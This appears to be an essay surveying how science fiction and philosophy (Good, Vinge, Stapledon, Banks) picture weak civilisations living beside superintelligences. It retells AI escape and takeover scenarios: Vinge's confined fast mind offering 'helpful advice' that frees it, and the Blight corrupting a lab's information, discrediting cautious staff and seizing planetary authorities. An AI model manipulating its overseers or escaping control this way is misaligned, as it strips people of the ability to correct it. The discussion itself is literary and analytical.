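# Superintelligences and weaker civilisations: how fiction and philosophy model their power and security

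## What these scenarios are about

Many novels, and a smaller number of philosophical papers, describe a universe in which minds of very unequal ability exist side by side. Some are roughly human, and others surpass humans by as much as humans surpass fish. Depending on the work, the strong exterminate the weak, rule them, look after them or never notice them. These plots raise the general question of what could keep a civilisation safe when it is too weak to protect itself.

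A civilisation like the present human one, with a single inhabited planet, radio telescopes, nuclear weapons and a few space probes, might share its universe with minds as far beyond it as humans are beyond fish. Vernor Vinge, the American mathematician and novelist from whom much of this literature descends, used the same comparison. He told David Orban in a 2008 interview, *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing that afternoon. A goldfish also cannot bargain with its owner, threaten him or work out what he intends. Yet some fish live for years in garden ponds, a great many end up in nets, and some in deep water never meet a human. The difference in intelligence is about the same in each case, so something else must explain why their fates differ.

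### Terms

A superintelligence is an agent whose thinking greatly exceeds that of humans in almost every field. A chess program does not qualify, because it surpasses humans only at chess. A superintelligence could be a machine, an enhanced brain or a planet of linked minds.

The technological singularity is the point at which greater-than-human minds arise and change becomes too fast or strange for humans to foresee. The Long Now Foundation explains the term by analogy with the centre of a black hole, where, in Stephen Hawking's words, "our ability to predict the future would break down".

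Power is the ability to get what one wants despite resistance from others. (In Vinge's novels, a Power, with a capital P, is a godlike being.) Security is a low chance of being destroyed, ruled or remade by another agent. The definition includes remaking because a skilled enough conqueror could alter a people's minds until they welcomed the conquest, and they would have lost their security even though nobody had died. The capability gap between two civilisations is the difference in their intelligence and technology. An agent's reach is the region within which it can act with full effect.

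The Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, sorts civilisations by the energy they use. A Type I civilisation uses the energy of a planet, Type II that of a star (about 4 × 10²⁶ watts), and Type III that of a galaxy (about 4 × 10³⁷ watts). The scale does not measure how intelligent a civilisation's members are or what they want.

### Stapledon, Good and Vinge

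In *Star Maker* (1937), the British novelist and philosopher Olaf Stapledon depicted most of the possible relations between strong and weak minds. The narrator, an Englishman, leaves his body and travels the galaxy with a growing band of telepathic explorers. Canavan (2016), in *A Dread Mystery, Compelling Adoration*, describes the novel as an attempt to map all possible systems of social organisation, and places it among books that reduce human history to a footnote to a footnote.

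Some of Stapledon's worlds have advanced until the whole population thinks as a single mind, and a few of these go wrong. Convinced that they must spread their own culture, these "mad" worlds cross space in travelling planets and attack peoples at about the human level, who defend themselves desperately. The Symbiotics, a partnership of a fish-like and a spider-like species in a small cluster at the galaxy's edge, instead hide from younger peoples to protect their independence of mind, and secretly help them through crises. They study harmless peoples who can advance no further but otherwise leave them alone, much as humans keep wild animals in national parks. Stapledon added the idea that great minds might differ in their aims as sharply as small ones do, and that the fate of the small ones would depend on the aims of the great ones. His worlds develop slowly, taking several billion years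 on average to go from animal life to maturity.

The idea of a sudden rise came from people who worked with early computers. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments (Muehlhauser, 2012). The British statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen, in an argument Muehlhauser traces back to 1959. Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could probably build one with the intelligence of a baby for many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected "an explosive development in science" at that stage.

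*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the version that later writers quote. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. It argues that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than humans can. Those machines could design even better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

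Good thought the last step unquestionable, but it needs a further premise. Each machine might design a better successor, but with each gain only half as large as the one before. The total gain, 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, would then never exceed 2. A runaway happens only if the designers' ability to find improvements grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding them, and the definition of the machine does not guarantee this. If Good was right, though, a large capability gap can open quickly within a single civilisation, without a stronger one arriving from another star.

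Good was hopeful about the result. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention that man need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, focused on this condition and wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

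Vinge presented the essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He had first published the idea ten years earlier in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, according to his own list of works, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. For an earlier use of the word "singularity", he quoted the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who remembered John von Neumann speaking of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

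Vernor Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected one of them to succeed within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected a break with the past because of an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such trials at far higher speeds would begin a period as different from human history as human history is from that of other animals. He later told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in an interview that the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before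 the change.

The essay also separates two ways of being superhuman. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind running very fast. Vinge argued that even a mind like this could not be kept locked up. He gave the example of a person confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free. Three years of the prisoner's planning would take about a minute and a half of the jailers' time. Strong superhumanity, which the fish in the opening case face, is a difference in the kind of thinking. Vinge found it hard to describe precisely, but he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would ever add up to a human insight.

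Vinge was gloomy but not definite about how superintelligences might treat humans. He thought extinction was possible and perhaps not the most frightening outcome, and he pointed to the different ways people treat animals. He also mentioned, as a wonderful and paradoxical idea, Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which is to treat one's inferiors as one would want one's superiors to treat oneself. He did not think governments could prevent the singularity even if they feared it, because each advance in automation brings such an advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Vinge, Vernor* calls his concept of the singularity influential and notes how widely later fiction took it up.

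### Four things a scenario must settle

Anyone who writes about unequal minds has to decide what the stronger agent can do, how far it can reach, what it wants and who else is there. A large capability gap mostly settles the first question, but it doesn't necessarily settle the other three.

Greater intelligence does not guarantee greater reach. Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner has an enormous advantage over its jailers, but at first its reach ends at the walls of the house. Vinge argues that intelligence can extend reach, which is plausible when there is somebody nearby to persuade. Distance is a different kind of obstacle. Stapledon's exploration ships travel at almost half the speed of light and would still need two hundred thousand years to cross the galaxy, so even his wisest worlds live in near isolation for a long time. He also gives his most advanced minds telepathy, which works across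 the galaxy and eventually decides its greatest war. Without telepathy, the same minds would have had a different history. How far intelligence can extend an agent's reach depends on physics, real or invented, as well as on the agent.

The aims of the stronger side are just as open. The mad worlds and the Symbiotics are both far stronger than the peoples they encounter, but the mad worlds conquer and the Symbiotics protect. Vinge similarly wrote that humans who amplified their own intelligence would carry with them millions of years of evolutionary habit that makes them regard competition as deadly, whereas a creature built from nothing might be much more benign. On this account, two minds of equal ability could treat the weak in opposite ways because of their different origins. Very great intelligence might still lead all minds to the same aims, whether kindly or greedy, but that claim about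 how minds work needs a separate argument, because the size of the gap between strong and weak is not evidence for or against it.

Third parties can change how secure a weaker civilisation is, even when the gap between it and a stronger one stays the same. In *Star Maker* the mad worlds form rival empires, and their wars wipe out many lowly, uninvolved peoples. One empire then masters the others and begins to destroy advanced worlds by exploding their suns. The Symbiotics and their allies have the power to stop it, but calmly wait until three systems of worlds have perished. Then they use telepathy to raise doubts in the minds of individuals across the empire. Within a few thousand years every imperial world has reformed itself, sunk into barbarism or committed suicide. A primitive people living under the empire did nothing to bring this about and was no cleverer afterwards.

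### Five views

Five views of what decides the safety of the weak run through the literature.

- Limits on reach: the weak are safe wherever the strong cannot act, as in Vinge's Zones of Thought novels, where the laws of physics cap intelligence in some regions of the galaxy.
- The character of the strong: nothing can restrain a sufficiently superior civilisation except its own values, so the weak are as safe as those values make them.
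- Total dominance: superior intelligence overcomes every obstacle, and the weak survive only if their survival happens to suit the strong.
- Universal fear: nobody can be sure of anybody else's intentions, so each civilisation hides and destroys any other it finds, which is the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin's picture of the universe as a dark forest.
- Shared norms: the strong have to live with one another, and the rules that they settle on may extend to the weak.

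Whether a novel can count as evidence for any of these views, and how far, is a separate question. Several of the views also apply to the strong, since a superintelligence may have great power and very little security. In Stapledon's galaxy, for example, the empire explodes the suns of three systems of worlds that are among the most advanced in the galaxy and rank slightly above their attackers. They do not resist, because they believe that fighting back would ruin what is best in them.

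In Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), a godlike being known as Old One has no such scruples to hold it back, but still falls victim to the Blight, a malign Power. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the Blight wakes after five billion years and absorbs or destroys millions of civilisations. Brown (2017), in *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction*, recounts how a human expedition released it by opening a long-lost archive, hoping to make its people rich.

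## Safety through limits on reach: Vinge's Zones of Thought

Vinge (1992) built the galaxy of *A Fire Upon the Deep* around the idea that the weak are safe wherever the strong cannot act. In the novel, the laws of physics change with distance from the galactic centre, and minds much greater than human can exist only towards the edge. Brown explains that Vinge chose this design because he expected the world after a singularity to be impossible to describe. The design also works as a theory of security, and some of his characters treat it as one.

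The theory starts from a remark by Blueshell, an alien trader in the novel, that the side with superior computing resources can win almost any economic or military competition. If he is right, a weaker people can be safe only where its stronger neighbours' machines do not work, and Vinge's galaxy has many such places.

### The four Zones

The characters speak of "up", meaning away from the galactic core, and "down", meaning towards it. The table starts with the lowest zone and ends with the highest.

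| Zone | Where it lies | Thought | Machine intelligence | Faster-than-light travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Around the galactic core | Far below human level | Minimal | Impossible |
| Slow Zone | Outside the Depths; includes Earth | Human level | Below human level | Impossible |
| Beyond | The outer part of the disc, and well above and below it | Human level, with strong help from machines | Up to about human level, and better with height | Possible, and faster with height |
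| Transcend | Mostly more than 40,000 light-years from the centre | Superhuman | Superhuman | Possible |

Pham Nuwen, one of the two main human characters, has been to the edge of the Depths. He once served in the Qeng Ho, a trading fleet of the Slow Zone whose ships reach almost a third of the speed of light. His captain was right that advanced civilisations existed, but he wrongly reasoned that the most advanced must live near the core, where the stars are close together and black holes can supply power. He took twenty ships inward to look for them, on a voyage that lasted a thousand years and covered two hundred and fifty light-years. Then the ships fell silent one after another, some after computer failures and some after gross mistakes by their crews. The survivors blamed a faulty component. By the end, Pham recalls, they were "staggering around at about IQ 60", and he thinks he killed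 them all by fooling with the life support.

Machines cannot think in the Slow Zone, although people can. *A Finite Future* (2011), an essay on the prequel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), describes artificial intelligence, faster-than-light travel and real nanotechnology as impossible there. The people in the prequel have never left the Slow Zone and mistake it for the whole universe.

Vinge's working notes are less strict. He typed comments to himself and his advisers into the manuscript, eventually making up about a quarter of it, and Clarinet published them with the novel in an electronic edition. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge warns that the notes are tentative and that later books may contradict them. In one note he suspects that machines equal to humans ought to be possible in the Slow Zone, but that building one from scratch would take more computing time than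 civilisations there normally last. He adds that he is not sure how serious this problem is. It could be quite serious for the security of weaker civilisations, because such a barrier would stop local inventors but not someone who arrived with a finished design.

In the Beyond, ships and messages travel faster than light, and a communications network links hundreds of millions of worlds. Ships travel faster the higher they are. A ship at the Bottom covers one light-year a day, but the main characters' ship, the *Out of Band II*, is expected to cover twenty-one thousand light-years in about thirty days because most of its route runs higher up. Machines also work better higher up. Visitors from the High Beyond wear headbands that link their minds to computers. The links work badly in the Middle Beyond, but most of the visitors refuse to take the headbands off there.

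A Power loses ability as it descends because its mind runs on machines that work fully only in the Transcend, and lower down they slow and then fail. Biological minds lose much less. Ravna Bergsndot, the other main human character, works at Relay, a communications hub in the Middle Beyond. She knows that the people of the Beyond are no cleverer by nature than those of the Slow Zone, but can build things that the Slow Zone cannot. The capability gap between a Power and a human therefore shrinks with depth, and may be small near the Bottom. Crosby (1996), in *RE: Zones of Thought*, a message to a mailing list, argued that the Powers are not necessarily better than lesser beings, only adapted to their Zone, as biology is to the Bottom.

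A Power can still act at a distance, but it needs a channel. Old One, a Power that later falls victim to the Blight, sends a ship to Relay and conducts most of its business there through transceivers rented from the company that owns Relay. For weeks its excess use stays below five per cent of the company's capacity. Then one night it takes more than sixty per cent, and customers on many planets lose service. In another note, Vinge considered making it exponentially hard to eavesdrop from the Transcend, which would explain why a Power needs a local agent, but he saw that this would make other long-distance links in the story implausible.

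### Ravna's ocean

When Ravna explains the Zones to Pham, she says that people are like dumb animals to the Powers. Humans treat animals in ways that range from charity to genocide, and the Powers have a million variations on each. She compares the Beyond and everything below it to the depths of an ocean. The beings at the surface are superior to the creatures of the abyss but cannot effectively reach them. The surface beings fish, and they sometimes poison the upper levels, but the abyss remains "a relatively safe place". She thinks human-level minds would probably not exist without the Zones.

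Her comparison allows for movement in both directions. Some goods that only near-intelligent factories at the Top can make, such as a fabric that cancels gravity, still work further down. They are the greatest physical wealth of the Beyond, and fetching them is deadly dangerous. Pham adds that there will always be little fish near the surface, "risking everything for a piece of godhood".

Ravna believes that the Zones make human-level minds possible, and her case requires only a few hostile Powers over a very long history. She thinks the Powers are variously malevolent, playful and indifferent, and that virtually all of them have better uses for their time than exterminating cockroaches in the wild. If so, the weak are safe most of the time because no Power is interested in them. But the network of the Beyond has existed in some form for billions of years. If a murderous Power arose only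 once in ten million years, a hundred would arise in a billion years, and without a barrier one of them might be enough to wipe out human-level minds.

### The Powers, and the study of them

Peoples in Vinge's galaxy tend to move out of the Slow Zone, by luck or long effort, and into the Beyond, where they build small empires. Some go on to the Transcend, where they become Powers or the prey of Powers. A human-level people whose technology has begun to advance rapidly reaches the technological limits of its Zone within a few thousand years. The Zones thus limit the intelligence explosion that Good described, except in the Transcend, where superhuman minds can arise so fast that they destroy their makers.

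Powers rarely communicate with the Beyond for more than five or ten years. Relay has dealt with Old One for eleven, which is why the marketing department gave it that name. Nobody knows whether the others lose interest, die or turn into something else, although thousands of explanations supposedly come from Powers themselves. Ravna prefers the simple explanation that a Power changes so quickly that within a decade it is no longer the being that used to communicate, which extends Vinge's analogy with evolution.

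The lesser peoples call their study of the Powers applied theology. Its experts classify Powers by their past behaviour. They regard Old One, for example, as a variant of a type that is rarely malicious, and they know which people it came from. Perhaps a third of the subject concerns how to profit from the Transcend without being harmed. Ravna's employer worries less about Old One's intentions than about its demand for bandwidth. Old One can outbid every other customer, and the company will still need those customers after Old One leaves.

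Applied theology gives the weak some warning, but it relies on a small and unrepresentative sample of the Powers' behaviour. Vinge suggested in a note that Powers may seem capricious only because lesser peoples have such a small interface with them. Even if a Power seems harmless through eleven years of commerce, that is little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The experts also have no category for events outside their records. They class the Blight as a known kind of "perversion", their word for a Power that preys on the Beyond, and are badly wrong.

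### How the Blight gets past the barrier

The archive that contains the Blight lies around a dim star just inside the Transcend, and its position helps the trap work. Old archives hold many recipes for powerful machines. Nobody can properly test a recipe designed for the Transcend anywhere else, and it may become sentient once it runs on the devices it describes. To learn whether such a recipe is dangerous, a people has to take it to the one place where it can do harm.

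The humans who found the archive took precautions. They built their laboratory more than a hundred light-years from their home world, Straum, and watched for deception. Ravna knows of a hundred similar cases and can guess what went wrong. The first steps of the recipe would have produced computers that were better than any in the Beyond and seemed well behaved. Some of their programs would have been near or above human complexity. These leaked onto the laboratory's network and distorted its information, so the staff could no longer trust anything they read. The most cautious staff looked incompetent, and phantom threats seemed to require emergency measures. The staff responded with more advanced devices and fewer safeguards. In Vinge's prologue, the Blight's trap includes six months without resupply, which the archive had suggested as a safety measure.

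(In an early draft Straum was an empire that released the Blight to avoid losing a war. Vinge came to think that version of the plot too weak. The researchers of the finished book want to get rich, though he noted that he did not mean to run down the pursuit of wealth.)

At this stage, some of the humans escape only because the Blight holds them in contempt. It regards them as microbes and lets them pack for an escape it means to prevent. Too late, it finds that they have loaded a data container onto their frigate. It uses a laser on one of the ship's sensors to enter the computers through a back door it had prepared, and the frigate blows up. The other ship, a clumsy freighter full of children in cold sleep, gets away with the Countermeasure, a device that had brought the Blight down billions of years earlier. Vinge wrote in a note that the Blight must not learn of this success, or it would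 prepare better for a fight in the Low Beyond. The plot therefore depends on the Blight's mistake as well as on the Zones.

The Blight then moves into the Beyond, where it cannot use its full intelligence. On Straum, Blueshell notices that certain officers of the Crypto Authority act as if one person were controlling them all. *LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge* (2026), a rereading of the series, describes how the Blight spreads along standard communication channels, takes over the sources of authority on each planet, and controls everyone else through them, with some rewards for the conquered. A mind that loses most of its ability on the way down can still rule if it finds other minds there to work with. The conquered peoples survive for a while, but their desires change.

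After some weeks the Blight stops growing. Conventional wisdom and Old One had both predicted this, on the ground that there are natural limits to how far such a being can extend its interests. Blueshell concludes that the Blight is settling into middle age. Vinge himself noted that he did not quite see why it had slowed, unless it was planning its attack on Old One.

By then, Old One has an agent in the Beyond. As Crosby points out, Old One cannot enter the Slow Zone itself, so it reconstructs a human, Pham, from the wreck of his ship. The arrangement helps Old One more than it helps Pham, who does not know whether his memories are his own. At times his personality disappears and the Power speaks through him. Ravna finds this hard to forgive, and Pham later gives her the weak assurance that nobody has taken him over the way the Blight takes over others.

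The Blight attacks in two places at once. At Relay it uses only means that work in the Middle Beyond. Its fleet arrives just as a few grams of self-replicating matter, which have drifted in over several weeks, begin to destroy the automation. This attack is a diversion from the Transcend, thousands of light-years away, where the Blight is killing Old One. Old One uses Pham's failing body to tell Ravna about it, and says that it never took the Blight seriously because the creature looked pitiful and Powers normally gain so much from cooperating that they have little reason to fight. Relay's owners, whose organisation had lasted fifty thousand years, had made a similar error. They had let others think they possessed dangerous gifts from the Transcend, a reputation that might deter pirates but did nothing against the Blight.

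The escape from Relay reveals another hole in the barrier. Blueshell and his mate Greenstalk, who own the *Out of Band II*, are Skroderiders, plant-like beings with very poor short-term memories who ride on wheeled carts, or skrodes, that remember for them. The design is more than a billion years old, and the Riders are among the few peoples to have stayed stable in the Beyond for so long. On the way to the Bottom, Pham and Ravna learn that the Blight can subvert any Skroderider through the skrode. Vinge remarked in a note that the Riders use the word "skrode" as humans use "hand" or "foot". If they regard the skrode as part of their body, they could hardly refuse to depend on it or think to check it for traps.

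The fear of the Blight also causes deaths. A theory spreads across the network that the Blight travels through humans, and fanatics who believe it destroy Sjandra Kei, Ravna's home and the largest human civilisation in the Beyond. The fanatics also come from the Beyond, so no difference in physics protects their victims.

### What the Countermeasure costs

After the freighter comes down on Tines World, a planet at the Bottom of the Beyond, Pham sets off the Countermeasure and dies. The Slow Zone surges outward by thousands of light-years. *Re: A Fire Upon the Deep ending*, a mailing-list message of May 1997, describes a tentacle of Slow Zone reaching up into the Low Transcend and engulfing the Blight, some nearby Powers and the part of the Beyond in between. The Blight's mind cannot run in the Slow Zone, so the Blight dies. The Countermeasure works by weakening everyone in its path rather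 than strengthening anyone, and the Blight loses the most because it had the most power.

The collapse also destroys thousands of civilisations and kills trillions of people. *Zones of Thought*, an entry in the fan encyclopedia Tropedia, explains that their lives depended on faster-than-light travel and the same advanced technology that sustained the Blight. It adds that the affected region is small compared with the whole Beyond. Minne's (2019) reference entry on the novel, *A Fire upon the Deep*, understates the loss by calling it a "significant cost to civilization".

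One can defend the Countermeasure on the grounds that it saved more people than it killed. The Blight had already taken over whole civilisations, and it meant to win back an empire it had lost five billion years before. But the people the Countermeasure protected lived elsewhere. Most of those who died had no say in the decision, and many must have lived in systems the Blight had not yet touched. The 1997 message compares them to ants, which die in large numbers when men fight near their hill, mostly because the hill is destroyed.

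It is also doubtful that anyone did this out of kindness. *LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge* credits the victory to superintelligences that care about the people of the Beyond. But Old One refuses to help when Ravna first asks and changes its mind only as it is dying, when it tells her that vengeance is a motive she would understand. Whoever built the Countermeasure left no account of their reasons.

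The sequel, *The Children of the Sky* (2011), follows the survivors, who are stuck in the Slow Zone. As the interviewer put it to Vinge in Publishers Weekly's *After Singularity, Chop Wood, Carry Water* (2011), the children from the freighter come from a more advanced civilisation than Ravna does, and they have fallen further. They grew up with machines of nearly superhuman intelligence and now have a ship's computer that feels to them like a pocket calculator. Some of the children come to believe that the Countermeasure was the real evil and that the Blight's surviving fleet is on its way to rescue them. Ravna knows they are wrong about the fleet, but they have more of a case about the Countermeasure, since it caused trillions of deaths.

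That fleet is about thirty light-years away, a journey of some ninety years at the speed of Pham's old trading ships. Then the boundary of the Slow Zone shifts. For a few minutes Tines World is in the Beyond again, and the ship's sensors suggest that the fleet has come ten light-years closer, which would cut about thirty years from that journey. Sailors in the Beyond know that the boundary moves, so they fit any ship that works near the Bottom with slower-than-light engines and cold-sleep equipment in case the Slow Zone engulfs it. The Slow Zone can also recede without warning, and a people that relies on it for protection has no way to prepare for that.

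### A cannon works in any Zone

The natives of Tines World have never had to think about Powers. A Tine is a small pack of doglike animals that together make up one person, and the most advanced Tines live much as Europeans did in the Middle Ages. When the freighter lands, the realm ruled by Woodcarver and the realm of the Flenserists, a more brutal movement, are close enough in strength that neither has overcome the other.

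The Flenserists kill the only two adults aboard and capture an eight-year-old boy, Jefri. His sister Johanna ends up with Woodcarver, along with a children's teaching device that contains enough practical knowledge for Woodcarver's people to develop cannon quickly. Steel, the Flenserist leader, has a better source in Ravna, who is still at Relay. He lets Jefri believe that Woodcarver is the aggressor and has him write to her. To protect the boy, Ravna sends designs for fortresses and for improved bows and flamethrowers. When Jefri asks for the bombs and aeroplanes of "oldendays", she tells him only that such things would take time to make and that her ship will arrive first. Once she is on her way, she helps Steel's people with cannon and radio after all.

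No superintelligence takes part in this, and the Zones do not prevent it. They limit what a machine can do at a given depth, but a drawing of a cannon is as useful in the Slow Zone as in the Transcend. A people in the lower Zones can therefore lose its way of life because of a schoolbook, without anyone from the upper Zones coming near it. Ravna's good intentions do not help much either, because she cannot see the war and has to judge it from a frightened boy's letters. If the freighter had carried only one child, one of the two realms would probably have had a monopoly on gunpowder.

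### Who put the barrier there?

Ravna calls the Zones a natural protection, and the oldest records of the Beyond show no time without them. Other evidence in the books suggests that somebody made them. *A Finite Future* treats the partition of the galaxy as the work of superhuman beings whose reasons the characters can only guess at. In the dying words that Crosby quotes, Pham says that the Countermeasure "was designed by something beyond the Powers". An agent that can move a Zone's border may well have been able to set it in the first place. Another message in the 1997 discussion points out that the Depths suppress human thought but leave human metabolism alone. Both are chemistry, so a law that affects them so differently looks designed by an agent interested in thought.

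Hal Finney, a participant quoted in the same message, doubted that the Zones could be meant for protection. He argued that they seem like overkill if the aim was to confine the Powers to the Transcend and leave the rest to lesser peoples, since the Slow Zone takes up much of the habitable galaxy and limits the standard of living of everyone in it. His objection counts more against a benevolent maker than against a maker of any kind, because the Zones could protect weaker civilisations even if they were built for another purpose.

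If the Zones do have a maker, the safety of the weak depends on what that maker wanted, and so still on the character of a stronger being. A barrier nevertheless has an advantage over a guardian, because it can keep working after its builder has died or lost interest, while a guardian has to keep choosing to help. It also holds against cruel and kind Powers alike. The Countermeasure weakens this advantage by showing that the barrier can jump thousands of light-years without warning to the people who live behind it. The known limits in the real universe, distance and the speed of light, cannot be adjusted in this way, but they only delay a stronger agent and do not make it less intelligent when it arrives.

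A ceiling on intelligence also does not stop those who live under it from harming one another. *A Deepness in the Sky* takes place entirely in the Slow Zone, some thirty thousand years earlier according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, around a strange star that may be an artefact from the Beyond. No Power can reach the star, but two human expeditions do, and one of them has a technique called Focus. Its doctors infect people with a virus, the "mindrot", and manage the infection so that the victims become tireless specialists who care only about their work. Their owners, who are no more intelligent than they are, treat them much like slaves, and the victims suffer what the Blight's conquered peoples suffer. The doctors cannot always reverse the process.

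People also do not want to stay where they are safe. Safety from the Powers increases with depth, but so does poverty, and the Depths, where no Power can ever come, have nobody to protect. Ravna pities the civilisations of the Slow Zone, which live and die without learning what the galaxy is like. Peoples who get the chance keep moving up, and most of the civilisations at the Top of the Beyond began as colonies from below. The Zones stop the Powers from coming down, but they do not stop weaker peoples from moving up. The researchers from Straum, for example, took their children with them to the archive and set up schools there.

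## Safety through the character of the strong: guardians, reformers and absentees

Most invented universes have no barrier like the Zones, and in many of them the weak cannot catch up, because the strong think faster and started thousands of years earlier. The safety of the weak then depends on what the strong value.

Novelists have imagined those values in different ways. Iain M. Banks wrote mostly about guardians, who look after the weak more or less as the weak would wish. Arthur C. Clarke and Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined reformers, who mean well and intend to turn the weak into something else. Stanisław Lem's superintelligence lectures to humans for a while and then stops talking to them.

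### The Culture and its Minds

Banks set most of his science fiction in the Culture, a society of about thirty trillion people spread thinly across the galaxy. It has no money, no laws and no compulsory work. Most of its people live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across. Superintelligences called Minds run many of the Orbitals and the Culture's starships. A Mind is to its ship roughly what a brain is to a body. The largest ships carry millions of passengers, and each of these ships could do alone whatever the whole civilisation can do.

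The Minds do not need humans for any of this. Banks (1994) wrote in *A Few Notes on the Culture* that humans aboard a starship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Humans still live very well, typically for 350 to 400 years and mostly in bodies that seem about twenty-five years old. They can switch off pain, and they leave drudgery to machines too simple to be conscious.

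The essay, which the novelist Ken MacLeod posted to an internet newsgroup for Banks, also explains why the Minds are like this. For nearly all of the Culture's nine thousand years, AIs have designed their successors to want to live, to seek experience and understanding, and to enjoy their own thoughts. A mind with those desires has a reason to prefer a galaxy full of odd creatures to an empty one. Banks used the same idea to explain why the Minds do not overrun the galaxy. Somebody could build a machine that copies itself until nothing else is left, but he thought any AI would find the project mad and, worse, boring.

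This account explains the Minds well, but superintelligences in general less well. The Minds would find a uniform universe boring because their designers made them curious, and a machine without curiosity would not be bored. Banks admitted that self-copying machines do occasionally appear in his galaxy, probably by accident. He expected minds of "a more rounded wit" to deal with them, which assumes that the curious minds will also be the stronger ones. The first generation also matters a great deal, because if AIs design AIs, its values can last for thousands of years, whether they are good or bad. On that point Banks claimed only that AIs might quite possibly agree to help their makers, and that their software might allow the makers to encourage it.

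His second argument was about politics in space. A state can surround a rebellious city, but a space habitat has to be nearly self-sufficient to survive, which weakens any distant government's control over it. The government could destroy the habitat, but it would lose whatever the habitat produced, and Banks thought that killing a hundred rebels usually leaves two or three hundred more. He argued that a government has to defeat every rebellion, while the rebels need to succeed only once. But rebels who win once could lose later, and the argument works best when the government needs its subjects. A superintelligence with automated factories would lose nothing by destroying a habitat, and it might be thorough enough to leave no rebels.

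Kindness is cheap in this setting. Banks calculated that the matter in one Earth would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with twenty times Earth's surface, and the loose debris in an average solar system is usually enough for at least one. The Minds give up very little to keep humans comfortable, so the novels seldom test how they would behave if they had to give up a lot. (Whether self-interest alone would lead them to spare the weak is another matter, since Banks made his Minds fond of people.)

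The Minds also restrain one another. In *Excession* (1996), one ship reads people's thoughts without permission, which any Mind could easily do. The others find this so disgusting that they shun the ship and refuse to use its chosen name. This custom protects people from the kind of remaking a conqueror might attempt, but it works only because most Minds already have the right attitude. A few AIs turn out to have serious personality problems, and the Culture offers them a choice of redesign, a limited role or supervised exile.

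### A ladder of patrons

A weak people may have several stronger neighbours of unequal power. In *Matter* (2008), Banks arranged such neighbours in a formal hierarchy. The Sarl, a feudal people at the start of their industrial age, live on the eighth level of Sursamen, an artificial planet made of nested spheres. Their immediate patrons are the Oct. The Nariscene supervise the Oct, and the Morthanveld supervise the Nariscene. The Culture is about equal in rank to the Morthanveld and has no authority over Sursamen, although the Sarl have more in common with it than with any of their official patrons.

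The system keeps the peace among the patrons, but it does not stop the Oct from using the Sarl. The Oct want something in a buried city on the ninth level, which belongs to the Deldeyn, another human nation at about the same stage of development. They manipulate the Sarl court and army into taking over the level. The senior patrons dislike the takeover but approve it afterwards. The Oct hope to dig up one of the long-vanished builders of Sursamen, whom they claim as ancestors. Instead, they find a machine left behind by the builders' enemies, the Iln, who destroyed more than two thousand such worlds. The machine kills every Sarl and Oct nearby with a small nuclear explosion, then heads for the planet's core to blow up the rest of the planet.

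The species that deliberately harms the Sarl most is the one just above them, which has a use for them. The Morthanveld are far stronger and hardly notice them. The Culture would probably treat them well, but it stays away out of courtesy to the Morthanveld. Sursamen's rescue depends on a family connection. Djan Seriy Anaplian, a Sarl princess who left home fifteen years earlier and became a Culture agent, returns because of her father's death. She kills the machine, and herself, by setting off the grain of antimatter in her skull that powers her enhanced body. In the epilogue a surviving servant, Choubris Holse, goes into Sarl politics with the Culture's secret backing, which gives the Sarl another patron without their knowledge.

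### Contact and its critics

Contact, the branch of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, protects weaker peoples, including from the Culture's own members. If a citizen with a private starship tries to make himself god or emperor of some backward planet, Contact follows him and prevents him from harming anyone. It also tries to make other societies kinder and freer, and leaves the dirtier parts of that work to a section called Special Circumstances. In *The Player of Games* (1988), Special Circumstances sends a champion game-player to the Empire of Azad, where a game decides who rules, and uses him to bring the empire down without telling him the plan.

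*Look to Windward* (2000) is about an intervention that goes wrong. The Chelgrians, a people descended from predators, have an oppressive caste system, and the Culture secretly helps reforming politicians gain power to end it. The reforms lead to a caste war that kills billions. The Culture admits its part and apologises. Quilan, a Chelgrian soldier whose wife died in the war, later travels to an Orbital to destroy the Mind that runs it and kill billions of people in return. The Mind discovers the plot and prevents the massacre. The Culture then sends a machine to kill some of the plotters in a way meant to frighten anyone considering a similar attack.

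The Minds had good intentions, enormous intelligence and long experience of such interventions, and they still misjudged the Chelgrians badly. They also ran hardly any of the risk, because a guardian's mistakes usually hurt the people it is guarding. Some Chelgrians found a way to strike back, but with help from powerful outsiders whom Banks never identifies.

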